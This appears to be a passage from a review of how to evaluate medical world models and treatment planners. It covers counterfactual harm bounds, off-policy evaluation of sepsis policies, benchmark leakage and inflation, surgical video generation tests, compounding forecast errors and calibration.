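Suppose every check succeeds, and a large trial confirms that 30% of patients die under treatment A and 20% under treatment B. Switching from A to B prevents ten deaths per 100 patients overall, but very different things could be happening to individuals:

- Twenty patients would die under either treatment, ten only under A, and none only under B. The switch saves ten people and harms nobody.
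- Thirty patients would die only under A and twenty only under B. The switch saves thirty people and kills twenty others.

Both possibilities fit the trial's results exactly. The share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and comparing death rates can't narrow that range because no patient goes through the same illness twice with different treatments.

*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows that patient world models can make the same predictions but disagree about how many patients a change of treatment would harm. In one example, the first treatment leaves a patient in one of three equally likely conditions. Everyone then receives the same care, and half of the patients in each condition die. Two models can agree on all of these figures, yet switching the first treatment harms nobody according to one model and a third of patients according to the other.

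The death rates alone, 50% under each treatment, would allow the switch to harm up to half of patients. Knowing about the three conditions lowers this limit. Each patient would either live or die in each condition, so at least two of the three conditions lead to the same outcome for that patient. At most two of the three pairs of conditions can therefore have different outcomes, so the switch changes the outcome for at most two-thirds of patients. Since the death rate is the same under both treatments, half of those changes are for the worse, so the switch harms at most one-third of patients.

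This lower limit relies on the assumption that whatever determines a patient's condition after the first treatment is unrelated to how the patient responds to later care. Frailty could easily influence both. Qi and Xiong calculate how the limit rises as the assumption weakens, until it returns to one half. When they tried the audit on two public clinical simulators, their refinement gave no tighter limits than a simpler calculation.

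More information about patients can also narrow the range. In a simulation in *What's the Harm?* (2022), the range narrowed from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as patient characteristics became more predictive. The paper also analysed a real experiment on programmes for unemployed people. For some changes of programme, using participants' characteristics raised the lower limit above zero, which was evidence that the change would leave some people worse off.

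If doctors know nothing else about a patient, B is still the better choice. But a developer can't cite the lower death rate as proof that switching harms no one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends that when a model can't verify the assumptions behind an answer about an individual, it should report uncertainty or bounds instead of a single confident simulated future.

### Scoring a sepsis policy without using it

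A planner's recommendations add up to a policy, and developers want to know how patients would do under it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from past records, without using the policy on anyone. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) writes the estimate as a weighted average:

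V = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the outcome for patient n, and wₙ is that patient's weight. Researchers calculate the weight by dividing the policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment by the doctors' probability of choosing it. If there were several decisions, they multiply the ratios.

Under a policy of treating all 200 patients, those who went untreated have a weight of zero. Doctors treated 80% of the severe patients, so each treated severe patient has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. They treated 20% of the mild patients, so each treated mild patient has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The estimated number of deaths is 32 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 50 out of 200, or 25%, matching the g-formula. If the records omit severity, doctors appear to have treated half of all patients at random. Every treated patient then has a weight of 2, and the estimate returns to the misleading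 34%.

Long courses of treatment create a further problem, because few patients may receive every dose a policy recommends. The AI Clinician makes a recommendation every four hours, or 18 in three days. If doctors independently chose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 262,144 would receive it every time, so the AI Clinician's 17,083 training patients would probably include none.

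A few patients who match fairly well can dominate the estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is 1.2. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of a 129,000-patient stroke registry, found an effective sample size of 93.6 in an evaluation on 44,894 patients. That is 0.21%, far below the 10% the study cites as a common minimum. The study attributes the apparent improvement from the learned treatment policies to confounding.

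Various refinements reduce the influence of extreme weights. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), rescaling the weights gives a steadier estimate but adds some bias, and doubly robust versions still depend on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tried four refined methods on sepsis records and judged all of them unreliable for that problem. This is a serious objection to the AI Clinician, whose published benefit rested on an estimate of this kind. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, wrote that they had demonstrated how learning from records could produce useful recommendations. An estimate this fragile can't show that following the recommendations would save lives,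 though the records may well contain useful patterns.

A learned simulator can run any policy as often as needed, but this doesn't make up for the shortage of matching patients if the simulator leaves out severity. *Sepsis World Model* (Kiani, 2019) built a simulator from intensive-care records, using the same kind of design that Ha and Schmidhuber had used for their car-racing game, and judged it largely by how closely its rollouts resembled real records. Yet even a simulator that reproduced the 200 patients perfectly, without severity, would also reproduce the 34% and the 26%, and a policy trained in it would learn to withhold the treatment. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a later simulator, says the simulator is only for comparing learning algorithms and not for studying sepsis treatment or guiding doctors.

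SepsisAgent pairs a learned simulator with a language model. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) reports that it had the best overall profile of value and safety among the systems compared. It scored 97.95 for adherence to sepsis guidelines, and fewer than 0.2% of its actions fell into either of two unsafe categories. The low rate of unsafe actions is somewhat reassuring, but the value estimates came from off-policy methods and share the weaknesses described above. The adherence score shows only that the system does what doctors already advise, which a much simpler program could also do.

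*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a policy designed with its evaluation in mind. A language model trained on doctors' decisions assigns an exact probability to each of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid. A second model then chooses among the more likely combinations by estimated long-term benefit. Importance sampling needs those exact probabilities, and its weights are smaller when the policy stays close to what doctors do. The drawback is that off-policy evidence is most reliable for policies that change current practice least.

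### Comparing forecasts with randomised trials

Randomisation breaks the link between how ill patients are and which treatment they receive, so developers can test a model against the effect measured in a completed trial. They can simulate the trial's patients under both treatments and compare the predicted difference with the published one. A large trial in patients like the 200 above would find death rates of about 25% with treatment and 35% without. The model that ignores severity predicts 34% and 26%, so the comparison would show that it wrongly predicts harm from the treatment.

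Researchers have run two tests of this kind on HealthFormer. In the nutrition trial described earlier, the model forecast how real participants' biomarkers would change. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) also compares the model's simulated treatment effects with the published results of other randomised trials, using synthetic populations built to resemble the trials' participants. A close match is encouraging, but the details of a synthetic population could make a poor model look accurate or a good one look wrong. The researchers don't regard HealthFormer as a substitute for target-trial emulation, and they call for further calibration against new randomised data.

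The comparisons covered continuous measurements such as biomarkers, not events such as heart attacks or deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. A model that correctly predicted fewer irregular heartbeats would have given doctors false confidence in the drugs.

Agreement with one trial is also weak evidence, because guessing would get the direction of the effect right half the time. Guessing would get ten out of ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. That calculation holds only if the developers choose the trials in advance and keep their results out of the model's training. The most informative trials are those that contradicted what ordinary records seemed to show, since a model that had only learned doctors' habits would predict their results incorrectly.

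Even a long run of successes would mainly support the model's estimates of average effects in the kinds of patients who joined those trials. It wouldn't show which individuals a treatment harms. A trial of two fixed doses also wouldn't test a schedule that a planner revises every hour. Researchers would need a prospective trial of the planner's own advice to do that.

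## What do benchmark scores show, and what inflates them?

Until somebody runs such a trial, claims about medical world models will rest mostly on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A high score supports a safety claim only if it measures something the claim depends on and the test cases were new to the model.

### What the common scores measure

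| Score | What it measures | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (discrimination) | How often a patient who has the event gets a higher risk than one who doesn't; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | The model can tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (0 or 1) | The probabilities are close to what happens |
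| Trajectory error | Average gap between forecast and measured values | Forecasts are accurate under usual care |
| Image similarity, such as PSNR | How closely a generated image matches the real one | A generated scan resembles the real follow-up scan |
| Fréchet video distance (FVD) | How closely a set of generated videos resembles a set of real ones | The videos look realistic |
| Task success | Share of attempts that reach a defined goal | The system can do the task under the test conditions |

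Developers often report several of these together. *PatientWM* (2026) reports AUROC and Brier scores for clinical events, average error for laboratory values, and, for planning, how often the recorded action is among the model's top choices. Like MeWM's F1 score, the planning measure reflects agreement with doctors, not benefit to patients.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would not change a model's AUROC, but a doctor would see a 10% risk where 20% was correct. Average error can hide a rare large error. A model that is wrong by 3 mmHg in each of ten hourly forecasts has the same average error as one that is exactly right nine times and wrong by 30 mmHg once, but the second model may have missed a collapse. Squaring the errors before averaging them separates the two models, with scores of 9 and 90.

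Image scores average over the whole picture. If a tumour fills 1% of a scan, a model can copy the previous scan, miss the tumour's growth and still match nearly all of the new one. *SurgVista* (2026) raises a similar objection for surgical video, where a whole-image score can't show whether the model moved an instrument wrongly or got the tissue's response wrong. Its benchmark therefore tracks points on the instruments and on the tissue separately.

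FVD doesn't compare individual videos at all. A video-recognition network turns each video into a list of numbers, and the score compares the mean (μ) and covariance (Σ) of those numbers in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) of zero means that the features of the real and generated videos have the same mean and covariance. Assigning each patient's generated video to a different patient would not change the FVD, so a low FVD is no evidence that a video shows the right consequence of an action.

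Task success is the measure closest to what users care about, but the definition of success matters. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) compares two planners on a real robot arm. An attempt succeeds if the arm avoids collisions and comes within 0.11 radians of the goal position. The new planner succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and the older one in 10, a difference too small to rule out luck. The success rate also counts a collision the same as stopping just short of the goal, although only the collision could injure someone. The new planner collided twice and the older one four times.

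### The same patient in training and test data

Medical datasets often contain many measurements of each person. If researchers divide the measurements at random, the same people appear in both the training and the test data, and the model can do well by recognising them.

Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, measured this effect in recordings of the forces under people's feet as they walked. The recordings came from 165 people, 93 of them with Parkinson's disease. Each model received 1.28 seconds of a recording and had to predict a 0.32-second stretch that began 0.16 seconds later. In the table, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The GRU is a recurrent network, and the MLP is a simpler network without memory.

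| Model | Short segments divided at random | Same recordings, but no overlapping data | No patient in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| MLP | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |

The GRU's error rose by 60% when it forecast for new people, compared with 20–22% for the other two models. It was the best of the three on the random split but the worst on new people, so a developer who relied on the random split would have chosen the wrong model.

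Overlapping data explain only part of the increase. In another test, on 54 people with more than one recording, Subramanian kept the whole test recording out of training. The GRU's error was 0.156 when the training data included another recording from the same person and 0.218 when they didn't. Whether this counts as inflation depends on the intended use. A clinic that retrains its model on the same patients for years could benefit from the lower error, but most patients in an emergency department would not be in the training data.

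Subramanian also tested whether the models' uncertainty estimates rose when their forecasts got worse. He used a common method, which repeats a forecast with random parts of the network switched off (dropout) and measures how much the answers differ. When he hid half of the time points, the transformer's error rose from 0.179 to 0.608, but the variance between its answers fell from 0.030 to 0.014. A doctor relying on that variance would have trusted the model more when its error had more than tripled. The variance may have fallen because the gaps were filled with average values, which made the inputs look more typical.

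The study covers less than a second of walking and no treatments, so its percentages may not apply to hospital records. It also tested only one way of estimating uncertainty. But the check it recommends, keeping all of each patient's data in one set, takes developers almost no extra work.

### Information from the future

Hospital records often give the time when something happened rather than when anyone could have known about it. In one MIMIC-IV stay, staff took a blood sample for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, and the result arrived at hour 48. A fair test of a forecast made at hour 44 must withhold that result from the model.

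Diagnoses are a bigger problem because hospitals usually assign the codes at discharge. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, tested what happens when software stamps them with the time of admission instead. They trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict which patients would die in hospital or within a day of discharge. Their data covered 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients with stays of at least three days, 3.2% of whom died in that period. These are the AUROC scores for predictions made six hours after admission:

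| Training records | Test records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Only what was available at the time | Only what was available at the time | 0.829 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Only what was available at the time | 0.642 |

A developer who backdated the diagnoses throughout would report a score of 0.965. The same model would score about 0.642 on a ward, where discharge diagnoses are not yet available. Backdating inflated the score and also made the model worse, because it learned to rely on information it would not have on the ward.

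Yang and colleagues didn't test a world model, so we can't use their figures to estimate how much the same head start raised EHRWorld's scores. Mu and colleagues could find out by removing the discharge diagnoses and rerunning their test.

Even careful researchers can miss this kind of leak. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of the same team's earlier model, which predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay. One of the inputs was the total length of the stay, which isn't known until the stay ends. The researchers removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

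Records of actions can mislead a model too. EHR2Trace keeps drug orders, dispensing and administration separate, because nurses don't always give the drugs that doctors order. When a drug isn't given, a world model that treats the order as the action would attribute later changes in the patient to a dose the patient didn't receive.

Filtering by availability works only if the hospital recorded when information arrived. In one of the three datasets that Yang and colleagues converted, 99.8% of the timed events had no separate availability time, so the software had to treat each event as known to staff as soon as it happened.

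### Population averages and hospital shortcuts

A model's forecasts can be fairly accurate even if it has learned little about any individual. If most tumours shrink by about 30% under a treatment, for example, a model can predict roughly 30% for everyone and usually be close. Developers often describe a forecast as personal because the model receives the patient's own history, but a model could receive that history and still predict much the same result for every patient.

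Gu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Place, Prior (P³)*, designed an audit for this problem. Their model, Cancer JEPA, uses two MRI scans from early in breast cancer treatment to forecast the encoded representation of a scan taken before surgery. They compared three forecasts for the same target scan: one from the patient's own history, one from another patient's history, and the average of the forecasts from 409 training patients' histories.

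The model's forecasts were slightly better when it used a patient's own history than when it used another patient's. The error was about 0.52, lower by 0.0015 (95% confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.0029). This shows that the model uses the history, but the comparison is a weak test of personalisation, because another patient's history could pull the forecast away from a good average. Compared with the population average, using the patient's own history lowered the error by only 0.0008 (interval −0.0007 to 0.0022), so the model may not have personalised its forecasts at all.

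The audit doesn't prove that the forecasts are impersonal, because Gu and colleagues changed the history only in the neural network that corrects a simpler forecast. They left the simpler forecast unchanged, though it also uses the patient's scans. They had already used the same 87 patients while developing the model. Still, a model whose developer claims personal forecasts should have to beat the population average, and on this evidence Cancer JEPA has not clearly done so.

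A model can also score well by recognising the equipment or the hospital. Gu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which AI systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on such shortcuts instead of signs of disease. For example, if staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can learn to recognise portable X-rays. Records can contain similar clues. Before converting one dataset, Yang and colleagues checked whether differences in file format revealed which group a patient belonged to.

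Testing a model in another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the second hospital's practices differ from the first's. If both use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that relies on the type of machine to identify those patients will pass in both.

### Realistic video, wrong surgery

Generated surgical video can look realistic and still be very inaccurate. *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's video generator Veo-3 on 50 clips from hysterectomies and pituitary operations. Veo-3 generated the next eight seconds from a single frame of each clip. Two surgeons from each specialty watched the real continuation for reference, then rated the generated one from 1 to 5 at three time points. The table gives the average scores at the first and last time points.

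| What the surgeons rated | Hysterectomy, 1 second | Hysterectomy, 8 seconds | Pituitary surgery, 1 second | Pituitary surgery, 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 3.72 | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.41 |
| Use of instruments | 3.36 | 1.78 | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Response of tissue | 3.06 | 1.64 | 2.84 | 1.78 |
| Surgical purpose | 3.11 | 1.61 | 2.03 | 1.13 |

After eight seconds the videos still looked fairly good, but the surgery in them no longer made sense. In one case, the real surgeon injected glue onto the membrane around the brain, while the generated surgeon wiped the membrane with a cotton pad. Telling the model which stage the operation had reached didn't help.

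The test was hard because a single frame doesn't show which way an instrument is moving. Veo-3 had no extra training on surgery, and newer generators may do better. The gap between the rows is the more lasting finding, because scoring only appearance would have missed the failure.

*REMEDY* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with newer models. It gave five open video generators the first frames of 900 real medical demonstrations, along with instructions for what should happen next. The 12 tasks ranged from knee replacement to giving an injection. GPT-4o judged the 4,500 resulting videos against checklists, which included items such as whether the chest sinks during compressions. A video passed only if it met every essential requirement and contained no critical failure.

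The best generator, MiniMax-H3, passed 28.25% of the time. Its pass rate ranged from 74% for physical examinations to 5% (one video in 20) for resuscitation. Scores for visual quality would have ranked the models differently. MiniMax-H3 came last of the five for technical continuity, which penalises frozen and repeated frames. The model that best matched the body movements in the real videos came last on both overall clinical measures.

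The judge, GPT-4o, was itself an AI model. On 450 videos that people also reviewed, its pass-or-fail verdicts differed from theirs only twice. On the finer scales from 1 to 5, however, its scores differed from theirs by between 1.0 and 1.7 points on average. Tan and colleagues don't give the reviewers' qualifications. GPT-4o also passed only 93% of a small set of real demonstrations, so even a perfect generator might not score 100%.

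These tests assess teaching videos, so a model could fail them and still forecast blood pressure well. They also judge whether one video is correct, not whether the model responds when the action changes. For a surgical robot, *SurgCast* (2026) further requires that different commands from the same starting view produce different movements that match the commands.

### Why no public dataset settles a treatment comparison

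Researchers can use public hospital databases such as MIMIC-IV to test a model's forecasts under usual care, but not to test directly whether it chose the better treatment, because the databases have no outcomes for treatments patients didn't receive. Trial data can provide average treatment effects, but can't be used to test the treatment schedule a model proposes.

Researchers work around this with semi-synthetic data, which combine real patients with invented outcomes. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) takes up to 24 hours of measurements from each of 3,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and uses a formula to calculate an outcome for any sequence of treatments. Because every outcome is known, researchers can measure exactly how much worse a model's choice is than the best one.

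Semi-synthetic data are useful for exposing methods that don't work. *CAETC* (2026) reports results on a semi-synthetic benchmark built from an older version of MIMIC. One step ahead, the Causal Transformer, a method designed to estimate treatment effects, had an error of 0.324, compared with 0.363 for an ordinary recurrent network. Ten steps ahead, the Causal Transformer's error was 0.999 and the ordinary network's was 0.715. Averaged over the ten steps, the ordinary network beat all three of the older specialised methods in the comparison. A developer who tested only one step ahead, or left out the simple baseline, would have missed this.

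Success on semi-synthetic data is harder to interpret. If the formula adds exactly 5 mmHg for every dose step, a model that assumes a straight-line effect will do very well. In real patients the effect may level off at high doses, and the same model could then recommend too high a dose. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) cites earlier work showing that common semi-synthetic benchmarks can favour particular methods. It also cites the reasonable defence that only synthetic data let researchers know the true effect and change one assumption at a time.

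Gao and colleagues use semi-synthetic data to show what happens to their method when a hidden factor influences both treatment and survival. Their test doesn't include the part of CaMeWM that generates scans, so a good result wouldn't show that this part works. No semi-synthetic test can show whether such a hidden factor exists in a real hospital.

### A benchmark that could refute a reliability claim

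A benchmark can show that the forecasts behind a plan are unreliable, but it can't prove that the planner helps patients. A developer might claim that a model forecasts blood pressure in septic shock at a chosen dose of noradrenaline more reliably than current language models do.

An independent group should hold the test data, drawn from hospitals not involved in development and from a later period than the training data. Keeping the data hidden also keeps it out of language models' training text. The group should limit the number of submissions, since a developer who submits 20 equally good versions can report the one that scored highest by chance. It should also publish separate results for each hospital.

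Every patient history must contain only what staff knew at the time of the forecast. Where the records don't show when a result arrived, the organisers should mark the time as assumed and repeat the analysis without those results. A drug order must not count as a dose if nobody gave the drug.

The benchmark also needs tests of mechanism consistency, in which the organisers change the dose. They should keep some of the known directions secret so that developers can't train for them.

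The organisers should compare the model, using the same history and tools, with repeating the last measurement, a population average, a simple regression and the best current language models. They also need to run new language models as they appear, or the claim about "current" models will go out of date.

Scoring should reflect possible harm, so it should penalize missing a fall below 55 mmHg far more heavily than a small error in a stable patient. Clinicians should set those penalties before anyone sees a result.

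The pass mark must also be fixed in advance. For illustration, it might require the model's severity-weighted error to be at least 10% lower than the best rival's in every hospital, with the 95% confidence interval for the improvement entirely above zero. It might also require the model to predict the wrong direction of effect for no more than 1% of dose changes. If the model only matched a language model, the claim that it is more reliable would fail, even if both were accurate enough to be useful. If it beat every rival on accuracy but often predicted that more noradrenaline would lower blood pressure, it would also fail, and no planner should use it to choose a dose.

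## Where do errors arise, how do they grow, and can the system detect them?

A failed benchmark shows that a system makes mistakes, but not which part needs repair. When the vasopressor adviser suggests a bad dose, the cause could be a faulty reading, a wrong estimate of the drug's effect, or a doctor who misread the screen. Retraining the transition model would fix only the wrong estimate.

### Eight places where an error can start

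| Origin | Example | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A pressure sensor slips, and the monitor shows 75 mmHg when the true pressure is 62 | Take a cuff reading at the same moment and compare |
| State estimate | The readings are right, but the model treats a bleeding patient as one with sepsis | Give the model the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed, and see whether its forecast improves |
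| Transition | The model expects 5 mmHg per dose step, but the drug adds 4 | Forecast one hour ahead from well-documented states, using the doses patients really received |
| Action description | The record lists a dose that a doctor ordered but no nurse gave | Replace the orders with the drug pump's log and rerun the forecast |
| Objective | The planner scores only blood pressure, although high doses can cut off blood to the fingers | Ask clinicians to rank pairs of outcomes, and compare their ranking with the objective's |
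| Planner | The search picks a schedule because the model overrates it | Score the chosen schedule again with a model trained on different patients |
| Display | The screen shows a forecast of 71 but omits the 20% risk of a pressure below 65 | Ask doctors to state the dose, forecast and risk after looking at the screen |
| Human response | A doctor accepts a dangerous dose, perhaps through automation bias (trusting a machine too readily), or rejects a good one | Give doctors simulated cases with a known right answer |

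When the advice in a case is wrong, testers can find where the error arose by replacing one component's output with the correct value and rerunning everything after it. If changing the reading from 75 to 62 makes the advice right, the fault was in the observation. If the advice is still wrong, they correct the state estimate next, and continue down the table.

State and transition errors are hard to tell apart in a single patient, because nobody can observe the patient's true state directly. If blood pressure rises by 4 mmHg instead of the predicted 5, the model may overestimate the drug's effect for everyone, or it may have missed that this patient's sepsis is severe. Comparing patients helps, because an error that appears in nearly all of them points to the transition model, while one confined to the sickest points to the state estimate.

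Errors can also cancel out. If a monitor reads 3 mmHg too high and the model's own error lowers its forecast by 3 mmHg, the forecast is right, and repairing the monitor will make it worse. Testers therefore need to retest the whole system after every repair.

### How fast can an error grow?

Suppose each step of a rollout adds an error of at most e, and multiplies any error already present by at most L. If the rollout starts from the correct state, the error after one step is at most e. The second step turns that into at most eL and adds a new e, for a total of e + eL. After H steps, the error is at most

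e + eL + eL² + … + eLᴴ⁻¹ = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, the sum is eH. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used it to bound the error of multi-step forecasts, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the version above. This formula gives an upper limit on the size of the error, whereas the (1 − e)ⁿ formula for language models gives the chance that an answer has no errors.

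L describes whether small differences between patients shrink or grow. It is below 1 when the body corrects them, for example when reflexes pull blood pressure back towards its usual level. It is above 1 when they widen, for example when low pressure reduces the heart's own blood supply, so the heart pumps less and the pressure falls further. The table shows the largest possible error if each hour adds at most 1 mmHg of new error.

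| Hours ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 24 | 9.2 | 24 | 88 |
| 48 | 9.9 | 48 | 960 |

After six hours the values in the three columns are close, so a short test would hardly distinguish a safe case from a dangerous one. After 48 hours the value in the last column makes no sense as a blood pressure, which means only that the formula no longer guarantees anything useful.

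Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If L is 1 and each hour adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg, the typical error after 48 hours is about 7 mmHg, not 48. But a model that overestimates a drug's effect is wrong in the same direction every hour, and its error can grow as fast as the bound allows. The bound also assumes that no step adds more than e, which may not hold if a rollout drifts into states unlike any in the training data.

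According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the growth factor can be the smaller of two values of L, one for the real system and one for the learned model. Developers could therefore limit the growth by training a model that damps differences, but such a model will be less accurate at each step for patients whose conditions really diverge.

Another option is to forecast a distant hour directly instead of chaining hourly forecasts. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) reports that direct forecasts had smaller errors than chained ones in a simulated spacecraft landing. In a hospital, a direct model would have to learn the effects of whole sequences of doses, but few patients in the records share any one 48-hour sequence.

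### Forty-eight hours of simulated intensive care

*Clin-JEPA* (Yang, Arora and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's errors grow when it forecasts real patient records. One part of the model, a language model, reads each hour of an intensive-care record as text and turns it into 4,096 numbers. The other part, a network called the predictor, forecasts the next hour's numbers from the earlier ones and the treatments. The researchers gave the model 24 hours of a patient's record, then let it run for another 48 using its own forecasts and the treatments doctors actually gave. The test covered 39,127 stretches of records from MIMIC-IV.

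The researchers compared the model's error with the error from assuming the patient wouldn't change after hour 24. In the table, a score of 1 means the model did no better than that assumption. The second row is for a variant with the same encoder, for which they trained a new predictor separately instead of training both parts together.

| Hours ahead | 1 | 6 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
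| Clin-JEPA | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Variant with separately trained predictor | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

The variant was better one hour ahead but much worse two days ahead. Even a 24-hour test would have shown only a small difference. A developer who wants to claim 48-hour forecasts therefore has to test 48-hour rollouts, because good one-hour forecasts don't guarantee good 48-hour ones. Two other variants, each missing a training stage, did even worse, with scores rising 6-fold and 66-fold between the first hour and the last.

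Clin-JEPA's own score rose by only 6%. Its absolute error grew by a factor of 2.21, but the patients' true states had also moved about twice as far from where they started.

However, a rollout can be stable without being informative. At 48 hours, Clin-JEPA's error was 1,297 in the model's own units, and predicting the average patient at that hour would have given an error of 1,312, only about 1% higher. Cancer JEPA's forecasts, discussed in the previous section, were also hardly better than a population average. The comparison with an unchanged patient also slightly favors Clin-JEPA, because each hour's text includes the time since the window began, so part of the change the model forecasts is just elapsed time.

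Yang and colleagues found that adding the rollouts to the patient's history helped to predict 28 of 34 clinical outcomes, with an especially large gain for death in intensive care within 24 hours. But the rollouts included the treatments doctors gave later, which can reveal that a patient is dying. That information wouldn't be available at the bedside when the prediction is made. The researchers also note that the model gives no measure of uncertainty and hasn't been tested on treatments other than the recorded ones.

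New readings limit this drift by correcting the state. In the example with L = 1.1, a perfect correction every six hours would keep the bound at 7.7 mmHg instead of 960. If each correction left an error of 2 mmHg, the bound would be about 11. Clin-JEPA's one-hour error was less than half its 48-hour error, so hourly updates should help there too, although the researchers didn't test this.

New measurements correct the model's predictions only for the variables measured. A new blood-pressure reading won't reveal internal bleeding that the model has missed. Later readings also don't help a doctor who has to choose between two treatments now based on their predicted effects in two days, because that choice depends on the full 48-hour rollout.

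### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner can't tell whether a plan scores highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good schedules, and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The planner picks the schedule with the highest score, which is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation is 2 mmHg, the chosen schedule will look about 5 mmHg better than it is. The planner could then forecast a pressure of 68 mmHg when the patient's will be 63, which is below the target. Searching 1,000 schedules raises the average overestimate slightly, to about 3.2 standard deviations.

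In practice, similar schedules have similar errors, which reduces the effect. Unusual treatments increase it, and the planner will tend to recommend the treatments with the least data in the records. If ten of the 100 schedules use doses that doctors rarely give, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3, the planner will pick one of those ten about 90% of the time.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation and warns that it gets worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model. It describes two common remedies. One is to keep rollouts short, which gives errors less time to grow but also hides any harm that appears later. The other is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. The planner can treat a plan as risky and lower its score where the models' forecasts disagree.

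An ensemble detects only errors that its members don't share. In the earlier example of 200 patients, any number of models trained without information on severity would all wrongly predict that treatment raises the death rate. Their agreement would make a harmful recommendation look well supported.

Developers can also penalise or forbid treatments that are rare in the data, as CaMeWM does with its 5% rule. But such a rule can exclude a rare treatment that would have helped.

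Hard limits on doses are the most dependable remedy because they apply whatever the model forecasts. However, they stop only the mistakes that someone anticipated. A cap on noradrenaline doesn't protect a patient who receives too little, and a dose below the cap can still be wrong for a particular patient.

### Can the model tell when it is unsure?

A system that could detect when its forecasts were poor could warn the doctor or withhold the forecast. Such a warning is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty matches its real errors. A single overall calibration figure can hide large differences between patients. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of low blood pressure and 200 of them develop it, its calibration looks perfect, but the true risk could be 10% in one half of the patients and 30% in the other. Calibration can also be good for forecasts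 one hour ahead and poor for forecasts 48 hours ahead, so developers should check it at each forecast horizon and in each important group of patients.

Small groups limit what such checks can show. If 10 of 50 patients in a group have the event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 33%, so the result is consistent with a forecast of 12%, 20% or 30%.

Fan and colleagues ask for calibrated uncertainty about whole trajectories, which is a stricter requirement than calibration at each hour. Suppose the risk of low blood pressure is 10% in each of the next three hours. The risk of at least one episode could be anywhere from 10%, if the same patients have low pressure every hour, to 30%, if different patients do each hour. A model can therefore be calibrated for each hour and still misstate the risk over all three.

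Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around a new forecast. Developers collect blood pressure forecasts for, say, 99 patients who weren't in the training data and sort the errors by size. For a 90% interval, they use the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 8 mmHg, a forecast of 71 becomes a range of 63 to 79, and the doctor can see that the pressure might fall below the target of 65.

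The method works however poor the model is, because a worse model gets a wider margin. It does require exchangeability, which means the new patient's error must be equally likely to take any rank, from smallest to largest, when added to the other 99. Then there is a 90% chance that the new error is among the 90 smallest of the 100. The assumption fails if the hospital starts to admit sicker patients or changes its dosing. Using the adviser can also break it, because the 99 errors come from doses that doctors chose, while a planner picks doses for which the forecast looks unusually good.

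Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across patients. If four in five patients are mildly ill and the rest are severely ill, the interval could contain the true pressure for 95% of the mildly ill and only 70% of the severely ill and still average 90%.

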